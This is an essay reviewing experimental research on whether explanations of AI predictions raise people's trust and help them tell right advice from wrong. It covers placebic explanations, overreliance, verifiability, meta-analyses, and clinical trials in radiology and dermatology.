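In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people seven charts from SHAP, LIME and similar explanation methods, about subjects such as credit risk, heart attacks and faulty circuit boards. Everyone saw each chart twice, once alone and once with a text about it by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. On five-point scales, the text raised people's ratings of how well they understood the model being explained from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. Leaving out the 53 people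 who failed an attention or honesty check made little difference, and an earlier run with 63 people and an older OpenAI model gave a similar gain.

Everyone had the chart, so this wasn't a comparison between explaining and not explaining. The texts also did more than describe the charts, because Truss and colleagues had told the model to finish with the benefits for real users and to include any improvements in accuracy. The circuit-board text reported that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' balanced accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Someone who trusts the system more after reading that may be responding to its track record rather than to an explanation.

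The gain in perceived understanding statistically accounts for nearly all of the gain in trust. But Truss and colleagues did not test whether participants understood the models better, and they accept that the feeling of understanding may have been an illusion. Although the text had six parts, participants spent only about 5 per cent longer on the pages that included it, and even that difference could be chance. Either the text saved them time on the chart or many of them skimmed it.

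### Explanations with nothing in them

The content of an explanation may hardly matter if people skim it and trust the system more anyway. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, using a mock-up of a system that the Dutch police use. In a survey experiment with 717 people, describing the procedure, giving the reasons for the recommendation, or doing both raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. After a second experiment, with 1,005 people, the researchers suggested that citizens may respond to the government's visible effort to explain, whatever the explanation contains.

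Psychologists had raised the same possibility about requests between people. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), a researcher asked to go ahead of people at a library copying machine. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60 per cent agreed if they heard no reason and 94 per cent agreed if they heard a real one, that the researcher was in a rush. Almost as many, 93 per cent, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is empty because everybody at a copying machine has to make copies.

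This result is easy to overstate. The empty reason worked almost as well as the real one when the favour was small, and Langer and colleagues expected people to think harder about requests that took more effort. The groups were also tiny: 9 of 15 people agreed without a reason, 14 of 15 with the empty one and 15 of 16 with the real one. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, notes that other papers have cited the study 1,514 times, often without scepticism.

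The post also cites a partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (Folkes, 1985), which reports four studies, three of them at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed to the request when the reason was something the person asking could control. They must have taken in the reason, at least roughly, rather than just reacting to the word "because".

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, applied the idea to software. They gave 30 people a fake nutrition app and asked them to plan meals for their mother, who wants to lose weight and dislikes salad. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got real ones, for example that the app uses age, weight and height to work out a minimum calorie intake. The other ten got empty ones, for example that the app needs these details "because the algorithm takes them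 into account". The app then recommended salad for lunch.

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Felt they had understood how it worked | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people per group, all with a background in IT, the small differences between empty and real explanations mean nothing. The difference between giving an explanation and giving none is large, but one of the "empty" explanations included a claim that the salad was better for the mother. People read that they would "reach the best result with the recommendation since it was calculated by the algorithm", which doesn't explain how the app works. The four people who chose salad after reading this said they wanted the best possible result for her, so they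 may simply have believed the claim.

Eiband and colleagues recommend that future experiments include a group that gets empty explanations, as drug trials include a placebo group. Truss and colleagues had no such group, so they can't tell how much of their gain came from the content of the texts and how much came from simply showing people a confidently worded paragraph.

Other experiments show that an explanation's content can matter. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), people used an image classifier that explained its outputs. They significantly underestimated its accuracy when the explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues), people had an AI's help in judging whether Eurovision songs were winners or losers. Some also got what the researchers call bogus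 explanations, which sound plausible but don't report how the AI reached its prediction. These participants were less likely to follow the AI than those who got no explanation.

Participants in these experiments could judge more for themselves than the nutrition app's users could. Most people can see whether an explanation of a picture makes sense, and many have their own opinion of a Eurovision song, but they have much less idea how a diet app should use a woman's height to plan her lunch. That may be why an empty explanation did so well in the app, although none of these studies directly varied how much participants could judge for themselves. A refused loan applicant is in a similar position to the app's users. She knows her income and debts but not how a scoring model should weigh them, so a vague letter might reassure her almost as well as an informative one.

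### What else moves trust

A disappointing result can lower trust more than an explanation raises it. Among Kizilcec's students who saw only their final grade, the disappointed ones trusted the system 1.16 points less than the others, while the short description raised disappointed students' trust by 0.70 points. *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?* (Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar finding from credit scoring, where people trusted the system less after it denied them credit. So a bank could raise trust in its scoring model by approving more applicants, even if the model got no better at predicting who repays.

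Accuracy matters too, at least when people can see it. Hunsicker and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six applicants for an office job, using the applicants' CVs and a suitability score from an algorithm. The score was about right for three applicants, but the researchers had lowered it by 40 per cent for the other three. On a five-point scale, people trusted the algorithm 0.44 points more after seeing the accurate scores. Nearly all of this difference was associated with whether people had expected the score they saw.

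This comes close to Jacovi and Miller's proposed test for warranted trust, since the researchers changed the system's quality and trust changed with it. But the participants had each applicant's CV in front of them. A loan officer has the borrower's file but may not learn for years whether the borrower repays.

Who runs the system also matters. Atf and Lewis describe a project in which Vienna residents helped create a tool that estimates a person's carbon footprint. The residents appreciated detailed explanations of the data, the calculations and their limits, but these hardly changed their experience of the tool or their willingness to use it. They trusted it mainly because researchers, rather than a for-profit company, had built it. If this is common, the same explanation could raise trust less for a commercial lender than for a university.

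The stakes in most of this research were low. Eiband and colleagues deliberately chose a low-risk app and don't know whether empty explanations would work for a medical decision. Participants in Grimmelikhuijsen's experiments read about a refused visa but were not refused one themselves. Kizilcec's students are an exception, because they needed their grades to get a certificate. Among them, more explanation did not reliably produce more trust. A single small experiment can't show that higher stakes caused this, but real applicants have better reason to read their explanation critically than someone filling in a survey for a few pounds.

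### What the questionnaires measure

Researchers use the word "trust" for answers to quite different questions. Kizilcec averaged students' answers to four questions, about how well they understood the grading, how fair it was, how accurate it was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Only the last mentions trust, and it is about classmates, not the algorithm. Including understanding is also a problem, because describing the procedure could raise the average just by informing students. But understanding would have had to rise by 2.8 points to produce the whole 0.70 gain on its own, so the other answers probably improved too.

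Truss and colleagues measured trust with a single question, about the model's prediction. Hunsicker and colleagues also relied on a single question for their main results, but theirs was about the algorithm. A loan officer might reasonably answer the two questions differently, since he can trust a model in general and still doubt its prediction about a particular applicant. Atf and Lewis combine answers to many such questions by pooling 90 studies, which may explain part of the disagreement between the results.

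Participants can also guess what the researchers hope to find. Everybody in the experiment by Truss and colleagues rated the same charts with and without a text, so the purpose was fairly obvious, and a polite person might rate the version with the text slightly higher. The average gain in trust was about a quarter of a point, which would result if one person in four raised their rating by one point and the rest kept theirs the same. Comparing separate groups makes the purpose harder to guess, but participants can still guess it when the explanation is the most noticeable thing on the screen.

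Even a perfect measure of trust would leave reliance to be measured separately, in experiments that record whether people follow the advice.

### When an explanation should lower trust

Jacovi and Miller's point that explanations should lower trust in a bad model also applies to single decisions. If the loan officer learns that the model refused an applicant because of a debt that isn't hers, he should lose confidence in that decision. If he keeps finding such debts, he should lose confidence in the bank's data too. Rudin and colleagues, quoted by Atf and Lewis, write that interpretable models can create distrust and "simply allow users to discern whether to trust them".

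This makes average trust a poor measure of whether explanations work. The loan score from earlier is right on 80 files out of 100. Suppose that good explanations raise the officer's trust by half a point on each of those files and lower it by 2 points on each of the other 20. The gains and losses both total 40 points, so his average trust doesn't change. A researcher who looked only at the average would conclude that the explanations had failed. The same researcher would count empty explanations as a success if they raised trust by a quarter of a point on every file, even though they had made the officer more confident in 20 wrong scores.

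An explanation can only lower trust in this way if people notice the fault in it. Hunsicker and colleagues gave half of their participants a chart of how five qualifications had affected each applicant's score. When the score was too low, the bars in the chart were also too low, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the chart with the CV. For example, one applicant had an above-average final grade, but the chart showed the grade strongly lowering the applicant's score.

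People who saw the charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 without charts. But they didn't find the wrong scores any less expected, and their own ratings stayed closer to those scores, even though the CV was on the same page.

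## Do explanations help people tell right advice from wrong?

Explanations can lead people to accept wrong advice more often, as Hunsicker's charts did, and still raise the number of correct decisions. Suppose an AI system advises a loan officer to approve or refuse each application. Without explanations, he accepts right advice 70 per cent of the time and wrong advice 50 per cent of the time. With explanations, these figures rise to 80 and 65 per cent. He has only two options, so he decides correctly whenever he rejects wrong advice.

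The table shows his correct decisions on 100 files. In each sum, the first number is how many times he accepted right advice, and the second is how many times he rejected wrong advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| AI right on 80 files | 56 + 10 = 66 | 64 + 7 = 71 |
| AI right on 60 files | 42 + 20 = 62 | 48 + 14 = 62 |
| AI right on 50 files | 35 + 25 = 60 | 40 + 17.5 = 57.5 |

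The officer behaves the same way in every row, and only the AI's accuracy differs. For every 100 pieces of right advice, the explanations add 10 correct decisions. For every 100 pieces of wrong advice, they cost him 15. If p is the share of advice that is right, the gain equals the loss when

0.10 × p = 0.15 × (1 − p)

which gives p = 0.6. Explanations that affect him in this way help if the AI is right more than 60 per cent of the time and do harm if it is right less often.

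With explanations, the officer accepts 13 of the 20 wrong recommendations, compared with 10 before. He could have made 80 correct decisions by accepting every recommendation unread, and the explanations have moved him closer to doing that. A researcher who counted only correct decisions, as in the top row, would miss this and conclude that the explanations had improved the officer's judgement.

An explanation might even raise his acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, which would not help him tell them apart. He would still make more correct decisions with the explanation than without it, as long as the AI was right more than 50 per cent of the time.

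### More acceptance, right or wrong

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, found a result close to the top row in an experiment on used cars. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw photographs, technical specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model. Three car experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose the cars so that GPT-5.1's verdict was right 75 per cent of the time.

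One group of participants saw only this overall verdict. A second group also got a short written explanation. A third got the overall verdict and two separate ones, which the model had reached from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. A fourth group got all three verdicts, with an explanation for each.

| | Overall verdict only | Everything |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
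| Accepted wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

With the fullest display, people made about five more correct decisions per 100 but also accepted more wrong advice. The same formula gives a break-even point of about 47 per cent. Even the best group was right less often than the 75 per cent it would have reached by accepting every verdict.

The written explanations had a slightly better result when Mishra and colleagues looked at them separately. They raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent, while acceptance of wrong advice went from 60.0 to 62.3 per cent, a difference that could be chance. The researchers detected no difference between the two effects, and they warn against concluding that the explanations made people more selective. Only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, so the experiment was also less able to detect a change in acceptance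 of wrong advice.

Seeing the separate verdicts affected people mainly when those verdicts agreed with each other. The researchers had made the overall verdict right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the other two agreed, so agreement did not make the overall verdict more likely to be correct. Yet when people could see that the two verdicts agreed, they accepted right advice 80.0 per cent of the time instead of 70.8, and wrong advice 75.0 per cent of the time instead of 62.5. Seeing that the verdicts conflicted made almost no difference.

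Both verdicts came from the same model, which could easily make the same mistake twice, so they were not independent opinions. In a real system, agreement between them might still indicate that the advice is more reliable, and people would then have reason to consider it. But participants never found out which of their decisions were correct, so they could not learn whether agreement was a sign of better advice.

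### When the AI is no better than the person

Experiments can more easily show whether explanations help people catch an AI's mistakes when the AI is about as accurate as the people, because they then gain little by accepting all its advice. Earlier experiments rarely met this condition. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes one about fake hotel reviews in which people alone were right 51.1 per cent of the time, people with an AI and explanations 74.6 per cent, and the AI alone 87.0 per cent. The explanations seemed to help, but using the AI alone would have improved accuracy more.

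Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) found a similar gap in an experiment where online workers estimated home prices with help from regression models that showed which features mattered most. According to Bansal and colleagues, people's average error was $331,000 working alone and $232,000 with a model's help, while the model's own error was $200,000. More worryingly, Mishra and colleagues report that in the same research, people who saw how a model had reached its estimate could be less likely to notice a large error, because they concentrated on the model's reasoning instead of the home.

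That result counts against Rudin's argument that readable models let people see what is missing. If a model ignores something important about a home, a buyer could in principle notice this from the formula. But checking whether each number looks reasonable distracts the buyer from asking whether the home is unusual.

To remove the gap in accuracy, Bansal and colleagues matched the AI's accuracy to people's. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks, which were judging whether beer reviews were positive or negative, judging book reviews in the same way, and answering questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. For each kind of review, they selected 50 examples on which the AI was right 84 per cent of the time. In a pilot, people working alone had been right on 87 per cent of beer reviews and 85 per cent of book reviews. On 20 LSAT questions, the AI was right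 65 per cent of the time and people 67 per cent.

The researchers then compared groups of about 100 people. One group worked alone, and another saw the AI's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage. The remaining groups also got explanations. For reviews, these were passages highlighted by either LIME or a researcher. For LSAT questions, a researcher wrote a short argument for the AI's answer. People who labelled reviews earned five cents for each correct answer and a bonus if they got more than 90 per cent right, which they couldn't do by following the AI every time.

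On the beer reviews, people alone got 82 per cent right and the AI got 84 per cent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence got 89 per cent, better than either alone. Those who also saw LIME's highlights for the recommended answer got 88 per cent. No type of explanation did significantly better than showing just the recommendation and confidence in any of the three tasks.

The overall figures combine two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved accuracy by 5 per cent when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's obvious mistakes on book reviews without help, and so learned to rely on it less. In a sample of people's descriptions of how they had used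 the AI, 30 per cent of those with book reviews said they mostly ignored it, compared with 23 per cent for beer reviews and 11 per cent for the LSAT.

These results depend on very few AI errors. An AI that is right on 84 per cent of 50 reviews makes eight mistakes, and the one that answered LSAT questions made seven. A couple of unusually convincing mistakes on the beer reviews, or unusually obvious ones on the book reviews, could account for much of the difference between tasks.

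Bansal and colleagues also tried to make the explanations less one-sided by showing some groups the best evidence for the alternative answer too, either every time or only when the AI's confidence was low. Showing it only at low confidence made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but they didn't get more answers right overall. One reason may be that doubting an answer is easier than finding a better one. Someone who correctly rejects the AI's answer to an LSAT question still has three others to choose from, so the calculation at the start of this section is too generous for tasks with more than two options.

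Explanations that more people found useful did not solve the problem either. For beer reviews, 53 per cent of people found the explanations useful when a researcher had chosen the passages, compared with 38 per cent when LIME had, but the two groups were about equally accurate.

### The average effect on accuracy

Haag pooled 33 experiments, from 27 articles, in which people chose between fixed options. He measured effects in standard deviations, so a value of 1 would mean that people with explanations scored, on average, one standard deviation higher than people without them.

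| Comparison | Effect | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Advice with explanations, against advice alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |

People's accuracy in the used-car experiment had a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, advice with explanations would add about six correct decisions per 100 compared with no help, but only about one of the six would come from the explanations. In the more careful studies, explanations would add about half a correct decision per 100, which is not statistically significant.

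Haag rated a study's risk of bias higher if, for example, the researchers didn't say how they had assigned people to groups or left more than a tenth of the participants out of the analysis. He rated only four of the 33 studies as high risk. Without those four, the average effect of explanations falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero. Low-risk studies didn't show smaller benefits in the comparison with no help, so weaker research makes only the benefit of adding explanations look larger.

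The estimate has also been stable. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) covered only nine articles and reported an effect of 0.07 compared with advice alone, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Tripling the number of articles narrowed the interval considerably but barely changed the average.

Haag pooled overall accuracy, which can rise simply because people accept more advice from a good AI. His figure of 0.09 therefore isn't evidence that people got better at catching errors, but it does suggest that they rarely got much better. If explanations let the loan officer in the first table reject all 20 wrong recommendations while he still accepted 70 per cent of the right ones, he would make 76 correct decisions instead of 66. An improvement that large would show up clearly in an average of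 accuracy scores.

The type of explanation made no significant difference. The average effect was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples of similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals. *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which a newer kind of counterfactual, the interval counterfactual, looked more promising. It gives a range, such as a living area of 85 to 95 square metres, instead of a single value, such as 90 square metres.

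Röber and colleagues asked 236 people to estimate house prices, using data modelled on the Dutch market. Participants saw ten features of each house and the AI's own estimate, with interval counterfactuals, ordinary counterfactuals, SHAP values or no explanation. After 20 houses, only the people shown interval counterfactuals had come significantly closer to the true prices than the people shown no explanation.

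The differences between the three types of explanation were not statistically significant, although Röber and colleagues describe intervals as superior. One type can do significantly better than no explanation while another that is almost as good narrowly misses significance. There is also little sign that people understood the AI better, because when they had to predict its estimates for new houses in a later part of the experiment, no group did significantly better than the rest.

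In the final part, participants could let the AI estimate the price or do it themselves. Those who had seen intervals chose the AI more often, but only when they could see all ten features. People generally made larger errors when they estimated the price themselves, so choosing the AI was usually sensible. But the intervals may have helped only by making people more willing to accept its estimates. The researchers never varied the AI's accuracy, and they acknowledge that they can't tell whether the extra trust was warranted.

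### What it costs to check

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest why so many results are disappointing. People can accept the advice, do the task themselves or use the explanation to check the advice. Checking takes effort, so they will do it only if it seems more worthwhile than accepting the advice.

In an invented example, people have to find the right exit from a maze and earn 10 cents for a correct answer. The AI is right 80 per cent of the time. Solving the maze or checking the AI's route always gives the correct answer but takes effort, which we measure by how much the person would pay to avoid it. The table gives the value of each option in cents.

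| | Accept | Solve alone | Check with the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze, clear explanation | 8 | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Hard maze, clear explanation | 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Hard maze, confusing explanation | 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| The same, but a correct answer pays 40 cents | 32 | 40 − 6 = 34 | 40 − 5 = 35 |

On the easy maze, people would find the answer themselves with or without an explanation. On the hard maze, they would accept the advice if they had no explanation but check it if they had a clear one. If the explanation were confusing, they would also accept the advice, unless the prize for a correct answer were large enough to make them check.

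Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these ideas in five experiments with 731 people and a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong advice as often as people who saw only the answer. On harder mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted wrong advice less often than the others. Explanations that were easier to follow reduced overreliance more, and so did higher payments for accuracy. In the last experiment, people thought explanations were worth more money when the maze was hard or the explanation was easy to use.

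Many earlier experiments gave people explanations that took about as much work to check as the task itself. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a reading test in which following the AI's written explanation took as much effort as reading the passage. In another task, people had to estimate the calories in a meal from a photograph. The AI's explanation listed the ingredients, but people still had to estimate the calories in each one and add them up, and someone who can't estimate the calories in a whole meal probably can't estimate them for each ingredient either.

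This account is more hopeful than the idea that people are simply lazy or gullible, because designers can make checking easier or more rewarding. Employers also influence whether people check. A loan officer with forty files to finish loses time whenever he checks one. If his manager counts finished files and never looks at which refusals were mistaken, the officer gains nothing by checking, and even a clear explanation may go unread. The mazes were an unusually favourable case, though, since anyone who follows a route can see whether it hits a wall.

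### Answers that people can verify

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. It starts from the example of a large maze, where finding a way through can take a long time but following a path somebody else has drawn is quick. Computer scientists know many other problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check.

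Highlighted text can work in the same way. If someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence with his birthplace in a trusted encyclopedia, the person can check the answer at a glance. Highlighting is much less useful for deciding whether a film review is positive. The AI might call a review positive and highlight a sentence praising the special effects, but miss the end, where the reviewer calls the film terrible. The highlighted sentence is in the review and is positive, so a person would have to read the whole review to discover the mistake.

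Feature attributions usually resemble the film review. They describe what influenced the AI, and the person still has to decide whether the answer is correct. They can reveal a glaring mistake, such as a lung cancer detection program highlighting a mark outside the lung. But Fok thinks such cases are rare, because an AI can give a wrong answer for a plausible reason. It can also give a right answer for a bad reason, and then a careful person may reject good advice.

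As evidence, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21 of them, the explanations gave people no real way to verify the answer, and people working with the AI did no better than the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was more accurate. In five, including the mazes, the explanations allowed verification, and people working with the AI did better than either alone. In the other three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone, but they did so even without explanations.

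The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld could see the results when they decided which explanations allowed verification. Deciding whether a study counts as a success also involves judgement. Fok and Weld count research by Feng and Boyd-Graber on a quiz game as a success, whereas Bansal and colleagues, who include Fok and Weld, list work by Feng on the same kind of game among cases where the AI alone did better. The maze experiments are stronger evidence, because Vasconcelos and colleagues varied how easy it was to check an explanation and people's behaviour changed.

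An explanation can also let people confirm a right answer without letting them rule out a wrong one. If the AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws a path through a wall, the person knows that the path is wrong but not whether another path leads out. Some answers take more than one path to check. If a maze has three exits and the AI names the nearest, drawing the route to that exit doesn't show that the others are farther away. Fok and Weld predict that people would need to see the shortest route to each exit.

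Lending is harder than any of these mazes because the right answer doesn't exist yet when the loan officer decides. No explanation can show him whether an applicant will repay over the next three years. Two applicants might have identical files and get identical advice, but one might repay while the other loses her job and defaults. By the usual definition of appropriate reliance, the officer was right to follow the advice for the first applicant and wrong to follow it for the second, although he had no way to tell them apart.

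Fok and Weld would rather judge the officer by his strategy. They say he relies on the AI appropriately if he follows it whenever he can expect it to do better than he would. That seems fairer to him, but it is harder to measure, because the bank would have to know how accurate he and the AI each are on every kind of application. Judging by outcomes still works reasonably well over thousands of loans, where good and bad luck largely cancel out, but it works badly for a single decision.

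By their argument, faithfulness also matters less for this purpose than the earlier discussion of explanation methods might suggest. A correct path through a maze is useful even if the AI found the exit in a different way, and a faithful list of a model's weights may be useless to someone deciding a single case. Fok also cites the home-price research by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues as evidence that people decide no better with models that are readable by design than with models that need a separate explanation.

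Fok and Weld limit their claim to a person using an AI's advice to decide a single case. The claim doesn't cover a rejected loan applicant who wants to know what would get her approved, and she still needs a faithful explanation.

### Making people think first

Designers can also make advice harder to accept without thinking, instead of making explanations easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*, including making people wait before they could see the AI's explanation. As Vasconcelos and colleagues describe the results, people who had to stop and think accepted wrong advice less often, but they also accepted right advice less often.

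The trade-off is the one in the first table, read from right to left. Suppose a compulsory pause makes the loan officer accept right advice 70 per cent of the time instead of 80, and wrong advice 50 per cent of the time instead of 65. If the AI is right on 80 files out of 100, he makes five fewer correct decisions with the pause. If it is right on 50, he makes two and a half more. A pause is therefore most useful with an unreliable AI, though a bank that knew its AI was unreliable would have more reason to replace it than to add a pause.

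Participants also did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking users which they trusted most would tend to pick a worse one. It might also have trouble keeping the better design in use, since people who dislike a pause will look for a way around it.

Bansal and colleagues suggest showing the recommendation only after people have given their own answer. In their experiments, people saw the AI's answer straight away and often used it as a starting point, which makes independent judgement difficult. If the loan officer answered first, the bank would also have a record of the files where his answer differed from the score, which it needs to measure how well he handles those cases. But he would have to work through every file himself, so the AI would no longer save him time.

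Fok notes that easy-to-verify explanations could make methods that force people to stop and think more effective, because people would have something useful to do with the time. With only a pause, the officer has time to check a file but may have no information to check it against.

### Making an error cheaper to find

An explanation helps people tell right advice from wrong when it makes errors easier to detect. The explanations for the mazes did this, as does a highlighted sentence in a reliable source. A list of the factors that influenced the advice generally doesn't, and neither does a second verdict from the same model. How easily clinicians reading scans or people questioning a chatbot can check the advice depends on what else they can consult and how much time they have.

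The loan officer can verify some of the facts behind a prediction, though not the prediction itself. If the explanation shows only that open debts lowered the score by 15 points, it doesn't help him decide whether to overrule the score. If it also lists the three accounts, with the name and date of birth on each, he may find within seconds that one belongs to somebody else. But these details wouldn't reveal a model that deducts too many points for every debt. An officer who sees one applicant at a time can't easily find that kind of error, and the bank would have to look for it in the repayment records of many borrowers.

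A bank could test such an explanation before relying on it by taking 200 old files whose facts it has confirmed, putting another person's debt into 20 of them, and giving them to officers with and without the new explanation. It would need to count separately how often officers accept the 20 bad scores and how often they reject the good ones, because overall accuracy could rise even if they caught no more of the bad scores. It would also need to time the officers, because if they find more of the planted debts only by spending ten extra minutes on every file, they are unlikely to keep doing so after the test.

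## What happens when professionals use explanations at work?

Most participants in the experiments so far had no special training for the task. Doctors and social workers have such training, and they can often compare a prediction with a patient's blood tests or a family's records. This should make it easier for them to notice when an explanation doesn't make sense. Trials, most of them in medicine, have found only limited support for this.

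### A model that mistakes old age for pneumonia

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and test results, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI and six with an AI model's predictions.

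The predictions for three of those six patients came from a reasonably accurate model, and the rest came from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023). About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps of the X-ray areas that had most influenced the model.

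Without AI, participants were right 73.0 per cent of the time. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased model, but this may be chance, since the 95 per cent interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. Even at the top of that range, they would recover less than two thirds of the lost points.

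These heatmaps contained visible clues to the models' bias. In one case, the model had inferred the patient's age from features such as bone density, so the map highlighted bones outside the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia, which the patient didn't have. Healthcare Dive reports that nearly 67 per cent of participants didn't know that models could be systematically biased. A doctor unaware of this might take a highlighted collarbone for a quirk of the display. Even doctors who know about bias can't be sure that the highlight is a sign of it, because there may be a good technical reason for a model to use the background of an image.

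The table also gives a rough idea of how much bias a hospital could tolerate. If a share q of patients get biased predictions, the average change in accuracy without heatmaps is

2.9 × (1 − q) − 11.3 × q

which falls to zero when q is about 0.20. With heatmaps, the same calculation gives about 0.33. The heatmaps might therefore make a flawed system somewhat safer to use, but their effects are too uncertain for a hospital to plan around the higher figure.

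### Explanations in a dermatologist's own terms

A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's decision, but not what the model detected there. The system described in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) shows both. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 images of melanomas and harmless moles with the features they use in diagnosis, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. The system learned to detect these features, and it diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two. It names the features and outlines them on the image. A dermatologist can follow how the features lead to the diagnosis, but still can't see how the neural network detects them.

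In the trial, 116 clinicians diagnosed images first without the system, then with its diagnoses, and finally with its diagnoses and explanations. Chanda and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of melanomas and the share of moles that people get right. Clinicians scored 66.2 per cent alone, and the table shows the results of the other two phases. The confidence and trust figures are averages calculated from the scores in the paper.

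| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreed with the system | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreed with it when it was wrong | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Confidence in their own diagnosis | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Trust in the system's diagnosis | 6.7 | 7.0 |

With explanations, the clinicians became more confident, trusted the system more and were more likely to agree with it. Their accuracy rose slightly, and so did their agreement with wrong diagnoses, but both increases could be due to chance. The explanations always came last, so practice may account for some of the changes.

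Chanda and colleagues report that confidence rose by 12.25 per cent and trust by 17.52 per cent, but the average scores in the table both rose by about 3.5 per cent. They seem to have averaged the percentage change on each image, which exaggerates increases. If a clinician's trust goes from 2 to 4 on one image and from 4 to 2 on another, the changes are +100 and −50 per cent, which average to +25 per cent even though average trust hasn't changed.

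Clinicians' trust was also a poor guide to how reliable each diagnosis was. In the last phase, clinicians could see how certain the system was, yet they trusted its uncertain diagnoses as much as its confident ones (6.96 and 6.95). Trust depended far more on whether they agreed with the system, averaging 7.55 across both phases with AI when they did and 4.8 when they didn't.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a special magnifier, tended to gain slightly more from the explanations. Those who rarely used it had the largest drop in accuracy. This makes sense, because an outlined "grey pattern" is useful only to someone who can tell whether it is there and what it means. But *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Gaube and colleagues in which explanations helped non-specialists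 to review X-rays but did not significantly help specialists.

### What newer trials add

A follow-up to the melanoma trial had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images while a device tracked their eyes. Explanations raised their balanced accuracy by a statistically significant 2.8 percentage points compared with using the AI without explanations. Their eyes also stopped more often on difficult lesions and when they disagreed with the system, so they seem to have put more effort into those cases.

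The benefit was larger in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), where radiologists checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions. Those who received explanations with the AI's advice reached a balanced accuracy of 83.8 per cent, compared with 79.1 per cent for those who received the advice alone. Both groups detected disease at the same rate, 90.4 per cent, so the improvement apparently came from fewer false alarms, which would spare some healthy patients further tests.

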